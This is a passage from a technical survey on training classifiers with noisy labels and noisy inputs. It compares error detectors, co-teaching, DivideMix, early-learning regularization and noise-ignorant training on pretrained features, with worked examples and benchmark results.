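No detector was best in every test. Average margin was slightly better under symmetric noise, and a clustering method missed 20.9% of the wrong labels in a tabular dataset of fetal heart recordings, against 30.6% for the new combination. Other versions of confident learning did better than the default, but none beat the new combination on any image dataset. Confident learning determines how many examples it flags, so requiring it to flag a different number could put it at a disadvantage. However, the new combination still missed fewer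 errors when both flagged the number that confident learning chose.

Cross-validation usually made detection worse. On CIFAR-10 with pair noise, the average-margin detector missed 18.7% of the wrong labels with cross-validation and 8.3% without it. According to the benchmark, this is because each model trains on less data and scores from different models may not be comparable.

Real errors are harder to find than artificial ones. The new combination missed 5.7% of the wrong labels on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, and more than twice that share with 40% human errors. In the Clothing1M class where wrong labels far outnumber correct ones, most detectors did no better than chance. The benchmark gives every detector the true noise rate, which practitioners rarely know.

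### Auditing a finished model

Someone who receives a trained model usually has no record of its training, and the model may already have fitted the wrong labels. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, detect them from gradients instead of losses. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights θ is

∇L = −(1 − p_ỹ)·∇φ,

where φ is the recorded label's score minus a weighted average of the other classes' scores. The derivative treats the averaging weights as fixed. As the network fits the label, 1 − p_ỹ shrinks toward zero, so the gradient becomes tiny. Dividing the gradient by its total size cancels this factor and leaves a pattern that shows which weights the example would change. The audit works as follows:

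1. Calculate this pattern for every training example, using the absolute gradients of selected weights in the network's last four blocks.
2. Average the patterns of the examples that share a recorded label.
3. For each example, find the other class whose average pattern is most similar.
4. Give the example that class as its label and recalculate its pattern.
5. Flag the example if its new pattern matches the new class better than its old pattern matched the old class.

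They tested the audit on networks that had fitted 99–100% of the wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 with 40% human errors, its AUROC for telling wrong labels from correct ones was about 0.96, compared with 0.74 to 0.76 for the loss. In all 22 noisy image settings, its score beat every other score computed from the final model alone. It was less reliable on text, with an average AUROC of 0.72 over nine settings.

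The share of flagged examples also underestimates the noise rate. On the same CIFAR-10 labels, the audit found 72% of the wrong labels and 97% of its flags were right, so it flagged only about 74% (0.72/0.97) as many examples as there were errors. It mostly missed confusions between similar classes. On CIFAR-100, it found 54% of the human errors that confused classes from different broad groups, but only 28% of those within a group.

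Removing the flagged examples and retraining raised test accuracy by 11.5 points on average. Early stopping would probably have recovered part of that gain, because the original networks had trained long enough to fit the wrong labels. Confident learning raised accuracy by as much, but it took about 23 minutes of extra training per dataset, while the audit took 14 seconds for 5,000 images. For anyone who controls the training, the loss after two epochs is a simpler way to find wrong labels. On the 40% human errors, it had an AUROC of 0.98, better than the audit of the finished model.

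### What a filter does to the training set

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples and 20% of its labels are wrong. A filter finds 80% of the wrong labels (its recall), and 70% of the labels it flags are wrong (its precision). It flags 1,600 of the 2,000 wrong labels, so it flags 1,600/0.7, or about 2,286, labels in total, of which 686 are correct. Removing the flagged examples leaves 7,714 examples, 400 of them with wrong labels, which is a noise rate of 5.2%. The filter reduces the noise rate by about three quarters but also removes 8.6% of the correctly labeled examples.

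On a nearly clean dataset, the same filter removes mostly correct labels. If 2% of 10,000 labels are wrong and the filter flags 80% of the wrong labels and 8.6% of the correct ones, it removes 160 wrong labels and about 840 correct ones. This may explain why filtering sometimes increases test error. In Pleiss and colleagues' tests on the original CIFAR-100, a filter that repeats cross-validation removed 27% of the images, and test error rose from 33.0% to 38.2%. Their own filter removed 13%, and test error fell to 31.8%.

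Relabelling keeps the flagged examples. If people check all 2,286 and correct every error, only the 400 missed errors remain, a noise rate of 4%. If a model supplies the new labels and is right 90% of the time, 229 of them are wrong, and the noise rate is 6.3%. That is higher than after removal, but the training set is 30% larger. Relabelling gives a lower noise rate than removal only if more than 94.8% of the new labels are right. That accuracy is hard to reach because filters tend to flag the examples that models find hardest.

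Down-weighting flagged examples is a compromise between keeping and removing them. If each one counts 0.3 times as much as an unflagged example, the 686 correctly labeled ones still contribute, but so do the 1,600 mislabeled ones, and wrong labels make up 10.5% of the total weight. Down-weighting works better when each example has its own score, so that the most doubtful ones count least.

### Why filters lose hard examples

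The 686 correct examples in this calculation are mostly unusual members of their class, such as rare breeds of dog. A network fits these slowly, so they have high losses, as mislabelled examples do. Raising the loss cut-off to keep them also lets in wrong labels. Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, separate the two groups by tracking how the predicted probabilities change during training. On CIFAR-10 with human labelling errors, they found that for hard dog photographs the probability of "dog" rose faster than that of any other class, even while the loss was still high. For cats labelled "dog", the probability of "cat" rose slightly faster than that of "dog".

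After every epoch, the method records the gap between the recorded label's probability and each other class's probability. It keeps an example if a statistical trend test shows that every gap is growing, and adds these examples to those chosen by another filter. Combined with a loss-based filter, it raised the share of correct labels kept on CIFAR-100 from 69% to 82%, averaged over four kinds of noise. Test accuracy with 40% asymmetric noise rose from 65.3% to 68.8%. The gains were smaller with symmetric noise, where the loss already separates correct from wrong labels well.

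### Co-teaching: two networks select for each other

A network that selects its own training examples can reinforce its mistakes. Once it fits a wrong label, that example has a low loss, so the network keeps selecting it. *Co-teaching* (2018) uses two networks to break this loop:

1. Start two networks from different random weights.
2. In each batch, let each network select the examples with the lowest losses.
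3. Update each network on the examples that the other one selected.
4. Begin by selecting everything, and reduce the selected share to 1 − η over the first epochs, before memorization sets in.

The two networks start differently and make different mistakes, so an example whose wrong label one network has fitted may still have a high loss in the other. With 50% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the original paper reported about 74% test accuracy, compared with 49% for ordinary training. In later tests by Pleiss and colleagues, the method reduced error from 43.3% to 13.5% with 40% noise, but only from 83.4% to 80.7% with 80% noise.

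Sheng, Sun and colleagues point out in *CA2C* that co-teaching's protection weakens during training because the networks become more alike. The method also needs the noise rate to decide how many examples to keep. With 1,000 examples and 40% noise, someone who assumes 20% keeps 800 examples, at least 200 of them mislabelled. Someone who assumes 60% keeps 400 and discards at least 200 correctly labelled examples. Co-teaching can also collapse when some classes are much rarer than others.

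Results with human label errors conflict. On CIFAR-10 with 40% human errors, Pan and colleagues found that Co-teaching raised accuracy from 77.9% to 85.2%, whereas Fan and Li reported that it lowered accuracy from 67.7% to 62.3%.

### DivideMix: using the rejected images without their labels

Discarding an example because of its label also discards a usable image. *DivideMix* keeps the image and ignores only the label, using semi-supervised learning, which trains on labelled and unlabelled data together. After a short warm-up with ordinary training, each epoch goes as follows:

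1. Calculate every example's loss under each of two networks.
2. Fit a mixture of two bell curves to each network's losses, and calculate the probability w that an example belongs to the low-loss curve.
3. Treat examples with w above a threshold as labelled and the rest as unlabelled. Each network trains on the division made by the other.
4. For labelled examples, replace the recorded label with a mixture of w parts label and 1 − w parts the network's own prediction. For unlabelled examples, use the average prediction of both networks.
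5. Blend random pairs of images and their labels, and train on the blends.

Unlike Co-teaching, the mixture model doesn't need to be given the noise rate. Suppose the low-loss curve has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 and covers 60% of examples, and the high-loss curve has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. An example with a loss of 0.3 then has a 56% probability of being clean, but one with a loss of 0.4 has only a 5% probability. Hard examples with correct labels are therefore easily mistaken for mislabeled ones, though their images still contribute to training.

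DivideMix reported 94.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a stated 50% symmetric noise, and 92.9% with a stated 80%, at which 72% of the labels were actually wrong. Much of this accuracy probably comes from its semi-supervised training, since Pan and colleagues reached 88.1% with 50% noise when they used the same kind of mixture model only to select examples.

### Early-learning regularization: holding on to early predictions

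Sample selection has to decide which labels are wrong. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) avoids this decision by training the network to stay close to its earlier predictions. For each example, the method keeps a running average t of the predicted probabilities, and the loss becomes

L = −log p_ỹ + λ·log(1 − Σⱼ pⱼtⱼ).

The second term falls as the current prediction p agrees more with t. Differentiating it gives the gradient for the score of class j:

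pⱼ − 1[j = ỹ] − λ·pⱼ(tⱼ − s)/(1 − s), where s = Σⱼ pⱼtⱼ.

Take the cat photograph with predicted probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2% for cat, dog and horse. Suppose its running averages are 90%, 5% and 5%, and λ is 3. The gradients for the cat score are:

| Recorded label | Cross-entropy | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | −0.05 | −0.90 |
| Dog (wrong) | 0.95 | 0.10 |

A negative gradient raises the score. The extra term gives the correct label far more influence than the wrong one, the reverse of what happens with cross-entropy. *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021) describes the aim as keeping the gradients of correctly labeled examples large while preventing those of mislabeled examples from dominating.

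On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, the original paper reported about 89% accuracy, compared with about 82% for cross-entropy. The running averages and the extra term both matter. Training toward the averages with cross-entropy, without the extra term, eventually made the averages fit the wrong labels too. The method also assumes that the early predictions are mostly right. If many examples of one class share the same wrong label, the averages preserve the mistake.

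### Corrections that repeat the noise

DivideMix and many later methods correct a label by mixing it with a prediction, giving the prediction more weight when they trust the label less. Fan and Li argue that this can replace one noisy label with another, because the prediction comes from a network trained on the same wrong labels. They examined the CIFAR-100 images whose human labels such a method had scored as most likely to be clean. The predictions agreed with the recorded labels 99.7% of the time but were correct for only 74.7% of the images, and 19.2% were confident mistakes.

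TRACE scores the label and the prediction separately. The label's score combines its loss, the agreement of two networks, and how little the image's similarities to other images change between the network's early and late layers. The prediction's score is based on the network's confidence. If the label scores 0.2 and the prediction 0.3, the usual mixture gives the prediction the remaining weight of 0.8. TRACE gives the label 0.2 and the prediction (1 − 0.2) × 0.3 = 0.24. The example then counts less than half as much as a fully trusted one, and a low label score no longer gives a doubtful prediction a high weight.

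Adding TRACE to existing methods raised their accuracy by an average of 0.5 to 1.2 points. These modest gains are consistent with the fact that a confidence score cannot detect mistakes made with high confidence.

*CA2C* trains one network on a short list of candidate classes for each image and another on the classes that the image probably does not belong to. Each network's predictions supply the lists for the other. A list that contains both "cat" and "dog" is less precise than a single corrected label but more likely to include the true class. However, both networks first train on the recorded labels, so systematic mistakes learned during this warm-up could persist in the lists.

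Meta label correction uses a small set of clean examples to train a second model that corrects noisy labels. This model takes an image's features and recorded label and outputs a corrected label. It is trained so that the main classifier, after learning from the corrected labels, does well on the clean set. This is slow because each adjustment must account for its effect on the main classifier's training. Nguyen and Ta (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization for Meta Label Correction in Noisy Label Learning*, tried a standard shortcut on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise. The classifier overfitted the clean set, and the second model became much worse at correcting labels. Their revised method updates the classifier only once per round and adds the second model's predictions to the clean-set loss. It trained faster than the original method and was more accurate than the other methods they tested,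 especially under heavy noise.

### What each method requires

Sheng and colleagues criticize many methods for relying on noise rates, thresholds or clean examples that practitioners don't have. The methods above differ widely in this respect:

| Method | What the practitioner must supply |
|---|---|
| Neighbour filter | A meaningful distance between inputs and the number of neighbours |
| Voting filter | Several kinds of classifier and a voting rule |
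| Confident learning | Predictions from models that did not train on the example |
| Average margin | Scores from every epoch of two partial training runs |
| Averaged probabilities with margin | The noise rate, or the number of labels to check |
| Gradient audit | The trained network and its training data |
| Co-teaching | The noise rate |
| DivideMix | Warm-up length, probability threshold and weight of the unlabelled examples |
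| Early-learning regularization | The strength λ and the averaging rate |
| *CA2C* | Length of the candidate list and of the warm-up |
| Meta label correction | A small set of clean examples |

The noise rate is the easiest of these to estimate. Checking 200 randomly chosen labels by hand estimates it with a standard error of about 3 percentage points when the true rate is 20%. Checking 200 flagged examples in the same way estimates the filter's precision, so one can judge whether removing flagged examples is worth losing the correctly labeled ones among them.

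## Ignoring the noise: plain training on pretrained features

The methods described so far try to outlast, down-weight, correct or remove wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues argue that practitioners can often skip this work. Plain, or noise-ignorant, training treats the recorded labels as correct and minimizes ordinary error on them. They proved that, in the worst case, no method that sees only the noisy data can do much better. They then trained a linear classifier this way on features from a pretrained network, and it beat the best specialized methods on most sets of human-labelled CIFAR images. Plain training did much worse in later tests on medical images.

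### Relative signal strength

The theory starts from a measure of how much the noisy labels reveal about the right answer at a single input x. Let cⱼ be the probability that x truly belongs to class j, and rⱼ the probability that the dataset records it as j. The relative signal strength is

S(x) = the smallest value, over all classes j, of (max r − rⱼ)/(max c − cⱼ),

where 0/0 counts as infinite. The denominator is the clean accuracy that a classifier loses at x by answering j instead of the best class. The numerator is the noisy accuracy it loses by the same mistake. When S is small, a serious mistake barely changes the noisy score.

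Suppose the clean probabilities of three classes are 0, 1 and 0, and the noisy ones are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The first class gives (0.6 − 0.3)/(1 − 0) = 0.3, the second gives 0/0, and the third gives (0.6 − 0.1)/(1 − 0) = 0.5. The smallest defined value is 0.3, so the strength S is 0.3. If the noisy probabilities were 0, 0 and 1, S would be zero, because always predicting the third class would make no errors on the noisy labels. S is positive only where the most likely noisy label is also the most likely true label.

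In Example 1, symmetric noise shrinks all differences between class probabilities by the same factor, so S is 0.556 at every input. In Example 2, where the dataset records 40% of A as B, S depends on the input:

| Probability that the input belongs to A | Probability of the recorded label A | S |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 0.2 |
| 90% | 54% | 0.1 |
| 70% | 42% | 0 |
| 40% | 24% | 2.6 |
| 0% | 0% | 1 |

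Values above 1 occur where the noise pushes the recorded labels further towards the right answer than the true probabilities do.

### The two error bounds

Consider all problems in which S exceeds some value κ for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the inputs. For any learning method, this group contains a problem on which the expected excess risk after n training examples is at least

(1 − 1/K)·ε + (constant/κ)·√(1/n).

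On every problem in the group, the expected excess risk of noise-ignorant training is at most

ε + (constant/κ)·√(V/n),

leaving out logarithmic factors. V, the Natarajan dimension, measures how many different labellings the family of classifiers can produce. For a linear classifier it is roughly the number of weights.

The first term comes from the inputs with a weak signal, and more data of the same kind doesn't reduce it. The factor 1 − 1/K appears in the lower bound because a method that could identify these inputs could guess their labels at random and be right 1/K of the time. The second term is the usual error from learning from a finite sample, divided by κ. With κ = 0.3, matching the accuracy possible with clean labels takes about 11 times as many examples (1/0.3²).

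The upper bound follows from the definition of S. Wherever S exceeds κ, a mistake that lowers clean accuracy by some amount lowers noisy accuracy by at least κ times as much. The clean excess risk on those inputs is therefore at most the noisy excess risk divided by κ. On the remaining inputs the classifier may be wrong every time, which adds at most ε. Standard learning theory bounds the noisy excess risk. In Example 1, ε is zero and the result agrees with the earlier formula linking clean and noisy error.

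"Nearly optimal" here refers to performance on the worst problem in the group, among methods with no other information. Another method may still beat plain training on a given dataset. For example, forward correction with the true transition matrix can find the right answer at the inputs in Example 2 where S is zero.

The upper bound also needs assumptions that a practitioner should check:

- The family of classifiers must contain the Bayes classifier for the noisy data. A linear classifier on raw pixels fails this badly, with an accuracy of only 41% on CIFAR-10 even with clean labels.
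- Training must find the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the noisy training set. In practice, people minimize cross-entropy instead.
- The number of examples must be large compared with V. A deep network that memorizes its training set makes no mistakes on it, but its V is so large that the bound guarantees nothing.

The third assumption is demanding even for linear classifiers. With ten classes and 1,000 features, V is around 10,000. For 50,000 examples and the noise of Example 1, the second term of the full formula, which has a constant of 16, is then about 36. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative here. It takes about 100 million examples to bring the term below 1. Bounds of this kind are usually very loose, so the calculation isn't evidence against the method, but it means the case for noise-ignorant training on ordinary datasets rests on experiments.

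Zhu and colleagues also worked out when the noise is class-preserving, meaning that the first term vanishes as the data grow. If the classes don't overlap, the correct label only has to be the most common one at every input. If the classes may overlap in any way, only noise that is symmetric at every input guarantees that the term vanishes, though the noise rate can vary between inputs. In a test of this threshold, a small convolutional network trained for ten epochs on MNIST scored 99.0% with clean labels, 96.6% with 70% symmetric noise, 84.9% with 85% and 9.1% with 90%.

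### A linear classifier on frozen features

Training a large network directly on noisy labels doesn't fit these assumptions, and Zhu and colleagues accept that specialized methods often beat it by a wide margin. They propose instead to extract image features with a network trained without the noisy labels, then train a linear classifier on those features, treating the recorded labels as correct. The noisy labels can't damage the features, and a linear classifier has little capacity to memorize wrong labels.

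Their best features came from DINOv2, an image network trained on 142 million images by self-supervised learning, which uses the images' own structure in place of labels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean test labels was 99.3% without noise, 99.1% with 40% symmetric noise, and 95.5% with 80%. They then used the human label errors collected by Wei and colleagues. The "majority" labels in the table are the majority vote of three workers, and the "worst" labels use a wrong answer wherever any of the three gave one.

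| Method | CIFAR-10, majority (9% wrong) | CIFAR-10, worst (40% wrong) | CIFAR-100 (40% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, DINOv2 features | 98.7% | 95.7% | 83.2% |
| Linear classifier, features learned from unlabelled CIFAR images | 91.8% | 87.8% | 58.0% |
| ProMix, the strongest earlier method | 97.7% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| DivideMix | 95.0% | 92.6% | 71.1% |

The linear classifier on DINOv2 features did best on five of the six sets of human labels and lost to ProMix only on the "worst" set. But in the second row, where the feature network was trained only on CIFAR images, the same plain training did worse than DivideMix on all three label sets in the table. The comparison therefore supports large-scale pretraining at least as much as it supports ignoring the noise.

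Zhu and colleagues estimated how much signal the "worst" labels keep by training one linear classifier on the clean labels and another on the noisy ones, then using their outputs as estimates of the class probabilities. By this estimate, S is zero for at most about 4% of the images. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points from clean to "worst" labels, which is consistent with the estimate, but the two figures aren't independent because both come from the same kind of classifier.

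Plain training on these features also has limits. With synthetic instance-dependent noise, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 98.2% at a 30% noise rate and 93.4% at 40%, but only 74.7% at 50%.

### Later results on the same labels

Other methods have since passed these scores by small margins, mostly by building on frozen features. Zhu and colleagues found that the sigmoid loss, a robust loss, raised accuracy on the "worst" labels from 95.7% to 96.7%, which is also above ProMix. On CIFAR-100, none of the robust methods they tried beat cross-entropy, though the margin term of Shi and colleagues later gained just under a point. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports 92.3% on the majority labels and 85.6% on the "worst" ones for its new training method, well below plain training on DINOv2 features.

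A nearest-neighbour rule may be better than a linear classifier. In *An Embedding is Worth a Thousand Noisy Labels*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues (2024) give each training example a reliability score of 1/k, where k is the smallest odd number from 11 to 51 at which the example's k nearest neighbours vote for its recorded label. If no k works, the score is 1/51. A new input uses the k of its closest training example, and its neighbours' votes count in proportion to their scores. An example whose label is confirmed by its 11 nearest neighbours therefore counts 4.6 times as much as one whose label is not confirmed at any k.

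Di Salvo and colleagues report that on DINOv2 features, this rule beats linear classifiers trained with either an ordinary or a robust loss, across varied datasets and kinds of noise. The rule needs no training but does take account of the noise. It depends on good features, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 99.4% with the large DINOv2 network but 84.1% with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

### Freezing and tuning both matter

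A pretrained network can still memorize noisy labels if training updates the whole network. Using a small version of DINOv2, Zhu and colleagues compared a linear classifier on frozen features with fine-tuning the whole network. With clean CIFAR-10 labels, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 96.1% to 98.2%. With the noisy "worst" labels, it lowered accuracy from 91.1% to 67.4%.

The networks that Li and colleagues audited for wrong labels had also started from ImageNet weights. After two epochs on the "worst" labels, one network's predictions disagreed with 39.5% of the recorded labels, almost the same as the share that was wrong. After 40 epochs, they disagreed with 0.6%. Stopping very early can therefore still help when updating the whole network.

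A linear classifier can also overfit when it has few training examples. In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained linear classifiers on frozen features of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With the 1,280 features of the EfficientNet-B0 network, the classifier has 12,800 weights, more than two for every example. With the software's default settings, accuracy fell from 88.8% on clean labels to 49.0% with 40% symmetric label noise.

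They then ranked the directions in feature space by how much the images vary along them. The first 40 directions held 98.7% of the measured differences between classes, so most of the others did little except help the classifier fit wrong labels. Keeping only about 60 directions restored accuracy to 85.0%. A stronger penalty on large weights, chosen with 1,000 clean validation examples, reached a slightly higher 85.9%, even though setting those examples aside left only 4,000 for training.

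Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem because they had 50,000 training examples and chose the penalty and the number of optimization steps by cross-validation on the noisy labels. With ImageNet features from a ResNet-50, accuracy fell by only 2.6 points at 40% noise. "Ignoring the noise" thus means using no special noise-handling method, but it still includes ordinary regularization. Noisy held-out labels are good enough for tuning that regularization when the noise is symmetric.

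### Pretraining on the noisy dataset itself

Some fields have no pretrained model like DINOv2 that suits their images. In *Pre-Train To Gain*, Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025) instead pretrain on the noisy dataset itself, using self-supervised learning, which ignores the labels. Their default method, SimCLR, makes two altered copies of each image by cropping, recolouring and blurring, then trains the network to give the two copies similar features and different images dissimilar ones. They then train the whole network on the noisy labels with ordinary cross-entropy for ten epochs.

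| CIFAR-10 noise rate | From scratch | ImageNet weights | SimCLR on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3% | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| 40% | 73.0% | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| 80% | 27.3% | 33.7% | 57.2% |

Accuracy rose from 72.7% to 78.7% with the "worst" human labels, and from 43.9% to 47.6% with the human labels for CIFAR-100. Pretraining also made the networks better at finding label errors with confident learning. At 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.85 to 0.90.

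The baseline is weak because it trains from scratch for only ten epochs, while the pretrained network gets 100 extra epochs on the images. Szczecina and colleagues partly addressed this weakness by extending the supervised stage to 100 epochs on CIFAR-100 with 60% noise. The network trained from scratch reached a lower peak accuracy and then overfitted faster. Their accuracies on human labels are still far below DivideMix's, so the study shows that pretraining helps plain training, but not that it replaces noise-handling methods.

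Pretraining on the target images can also beat a large general-purpose network when the images are unusual. On the EuroSAT satellite photographs with 40% symmetric noise, the best self-supervised method reached 96.2%, compared with 92.6% for a linear classifier on frozen DINOv2 features and 83.2% for training from scratch. But pretraining this way needs enough images. On an image-segmentation task with about 1,500 training images, ImageNet weights did much better than pretraining on those images alone, and combining the two did best.

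### Skin lesions and blood cells

The strongest evidence against ignoring the noise comes from *Beyond Small-Loss* (Li and Wang, 2026). They used frozen DINOv2 features to classify 25,331 photographs of skin lesions into eight diagnoses, the most common of which has about 54 times as many images as the rarest. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, so a rare diagnosis counts as much as a common one. Asymmetric noise changed labels to a similar diagnosis, such as from melanoma to mole. All the methods in the table except the linear classifier train small networks with a hidden layer of 256 units.

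| Method | No added noise | 40% symmetric | 40% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 62.2% | 40.9% | 48.1% |
| Plain cross-entropy | 68.4% | 45.4% | 53.6% |
| Early-learning regularization | 63.4% | 55.6% | 53.3% |
| Agreement filter | 66.0% | 51.9% | 56.7% |
| Co-teaching | 63.2% | 50.5% | 35.1% |

Under symmetric noise, early-learning regularization, which keeps a network's predictions close to its earlier ones, beat plain cross-entropy by ten points. Under asymmetric noise, it did no better than cross-entropy, and the agreement filter performed best. The filter trains a linear classifier on all the examples, keeps those whose recorded label matches the classifier's prediction, and trains a small network on them. A second round of filtering adds little.

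Co-teaching, in which two networks pick low-loss examples for each other, collapsed under asymmetric noise. It recognized 82.5% of moles but none of the images in three diagnoses, including squamous cell carcinoma, a cancer. Its ordinary accuracy was still 68.1%. Li and Wang explain that rare classes have high losses, so selecting from a single ranking of all examples discards them. Co-teaching also collapsed with two other pretrained networks, but not on blood-cell images, where the classes are much closer in size and it scored 94.1%.

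The reversal between early-learning regularization and the filter is less general. On blood cells, early-learning regularization ranked first under both kinds of noise. On skin lesions with asymmetric noise, plain cross-entropy using features from BiomedCLIP, a network pretrained on biomedical images, scored 51.8%, slightly above both early-learning regularization and the filter.

Li and Wang also conclude that the small-loss criterion fails on frozen features, because the losses of correct and wrong labels overlap by 53% to 61%. Their own comparison doesn't support so strong a claim. When both signals selected the same number of examples, these shares of the selected labels were correct:

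| Noise | Lowest losses | Prediction agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| 40% symmetric | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| 40% asymmetric | 82.2% | 79.2% |

Ranking by loss was more precise in both cases and kept more of the correct labels. The examples with the lowest losses can be mostly clean even when the losses of clean and mislabeled examples overlap heavily. Agreement has the advantage of needing no estimate of the noise rate, and its precision changes less with the kind of noise.

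### Why the two sides differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what each side measures. The bounds and the CIFAR results concern ordinary accuracy. Li and Wang count 239 images of dermatofibroma, the rarest diagnosis, which make up under 1% of the dataset. A classifier could miss all of them and lose less than a point of ordinary accuracy, but it would lose an eighth of the maximum balanced accuracy, which weights every diagnosis equally.

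Imbalance also makes symmetric noise worse for rare classes. At 40% noise, about 143 of the 239 dermatofibroma images keep their label, while about 1,434 images of other diagnoses are mislabelled as dermatofibroma, so only 9% of the images with that label are correct. The noisy labels also understate the imbalance, with about 5 moles per dermatofibroma instead of 54. Li and Wang weight the loss to make up for imbalance, but weights calculated from the noisy labels would correct only a small part of it.

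Feature quality determines how much harm asymmetric noise can do. DINOv2 features separate the CIFAR-10 classes almost perfectly, so few images lie in the range where asymmetric noise changes the best answer. The skin diagnoses overlap heavily even without added noise, so many more of those images probably lie in that range. If melanomas are labeled as moles 40% of the time and moles keep their labels, every image with a 50% to 83% chance of being melanoma has a signal strength of zero, as in Example 2. No amount of data would correct plain training's predictions on those images.

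That can't explain the losses under symmetric noise, where S is 0.54 at every input with eight classes. It also can't explain the small network's results on the blood cells, where accuracy fell from 98.5% with clean labels to 89.4% with 40% symmetric noise. Early-learning regularization reached 97.3%, so the features still held the information. The small network has about 199,000 weights for a dataset of 17,092 images, enough to memorize wrong labels. On the CIFAR features, where a linear classifier had 50,000 examples and a tuned penalty, early-learning regularization didn't improve accuracy on the "worst" labels (95.6% against 95.7%), probably because there was little memorization to prevent.

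The linear classifier on skin lesions is the closest match to the method that Zhu and colleagues recommend, and it lost 21 points under symmetric noise. But Li and Wang do not report tuning its penalty, and the default settings in Wang and Zhang's experiments caused even larger losses that tuning mostly reversed. Training a linear classifier with a tuned penalty on the skin-lesion features, and scoring it by both ordinary and balanced accuracy, would show how much of the gap is due to overfitting and how much to imbalance. Neither group ran that test, which would take little compute because the features need to be computed only once.

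## Training and testing on noisy inputs

The methods described so far deal with wrong labels. When only the inputs are noisy, a classifier can fit its whole training set without learning any wrong labels, but it can still overfit by associating labels with random details of the corrupted inputs. It may also have to classify corrupted inputs once it is in use, and cleaning the training set does not remove that difficulty.

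### Fixed noise and fresh noise

A hospital's old records hold one set of readings per patient, including any errors the instruments made that day. The learning algorithm sees the same errors on every pass through the data, so a flexible classifier can use them to identify individual patients. It can learn that the patient with a blood pressure of 137.2 and a temperature of 36.91 was ill, although readings taken a minute later would have been different. This rule doesn't help it classify other patients, even though the label is correct.

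Practitioners deliberately add fresh noise during training, changing every feature by a new random amount each time the algorithm reads an example. Because the noise differs at every pass, the classifier can't use it to recognize individual examples, and only patterns that remain detectable despite the noise help to predict the label. Training this way can raise accuracy even on clean inputs.

### Small fresh noise as a penalty

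Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what fresh noise does when it is small. Take a network with one output y(x), a target t and the squared error ½(y − t)². Add a random vector ξ to the input, with mean zero and variance σ² in each feature, independent between features. A Taylor expansion gives the output at the noisy input:

y(x + ξ) ≈ y(x) + Σᵢ ξᵢ·∂y/∂xᵢ + ½ ΣᵢΣⱼ ξᵢξⱼ·∂²y/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.

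Put this into the squared error and average over the noise. The terms with a single ξᵢ average to zero, and the products ξᵢξⱼ average to σ² when i = j and to zero otherwise. To order σ², what remains is

½(y − t)² + (σ²/2)·Σᵢ (∂y/∂xᵢ)² + (σ²/2)·(y − t)·Σᵢ ∂²y/∂xᵢ².

The last term is awkward because it can be negative. Bishop's main step shows that it drops out. The network that minimizes the total error outputs the average target at each input, plus a correction of order σ². The average of y − t at that input is then also of order σ², which makes the whole term of order σ⁴. (Bishop prints this term with an extra factor of ½, which changes nothing, since the term vanishes.) Training with small fresh noise therefore has the same solution as training on clean inputs with the penalty

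(σ²/2)·Σᵢ (∂y/∂xᵢ)²,

averaged over the data. The penalty is large when a small change in an input changes the output a lot.

Suppose two thermometers measure the same quantity, whose true value is +1 or −1, and a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ predicts that value from their readings. Without noise, any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, even if the model uses only one thermometer. Training with independent noise of variance σ² on each reading adds a penalty of (σ²/2)(w₁² + w₂²) to the expected loss. Among weights that add up to 1, the penalty is half as large when they are equal as when the model uses only one thermometer. The best weights are each 1/(2 + σ²), or about 0.44 when σ = 0.5. The penalty is ordinary weight decay, and it is exact at any noise level because a linear model's second derivatives with respect to its inputs are zero.

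With cross-entropy and two classes, Bishop's penalty is the squared sensitivity of the network's score times p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. The penalty is about five times as strong at 50% confidence as at 95%, so it acts mostly near the boundary between classes. To fit an isolated wrong label, a network has to change its output sharply around a single input. Fresh input noise should therefore slow the memorization of wrong labels, at least in small networks.

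The argument requires small noise, plenty of data and a network flexible enough to approach the average target. It also requires averaging over many draws of ξ, which a fixed corrupted dataset doesn't provide. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, describe the same effect as the network learning a target function blurred by the noise distribution. They also note that training needs many more passes to average out the noise. Bishop suggests minimizing the penalty directly instead of adding noise.

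### Does input noise or label noise do more harm?

According to SCI2S, a 2004 comparison by Xingquan Zhu and Xindong Wu found that input noise does more harm than label noise, and that it does the most harm in features closely tied to the class. Other summaries of the same comparison give the opposite ranking. Neither ranking can hold in general, because the result depends on whether the test inputs are noisy and how redundant the features are.

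Take two equal classes and a yes/no feature that always matches the class. Corrupt 20% of either the labels or the feature values, and give the classifier plenty of data. Then repeat the exercise with three such features, each with its own independent errors:

| Noise | Accuracy with one feature | Accuracy with three features |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, in training only | 100% | 100% |
| Inputs, in training only | 100% | 100% |
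| Inputs, in training and test | 80% | 89.6% |

Neither kind of noise does lasting harm in training, because both leave the correct answer in the majority. Corrupted test inputs lose information that no training method can restore. Errors in the most important features do the most damage unless other features carry the same information, which is consistent with the second finding that SCI2S reports.

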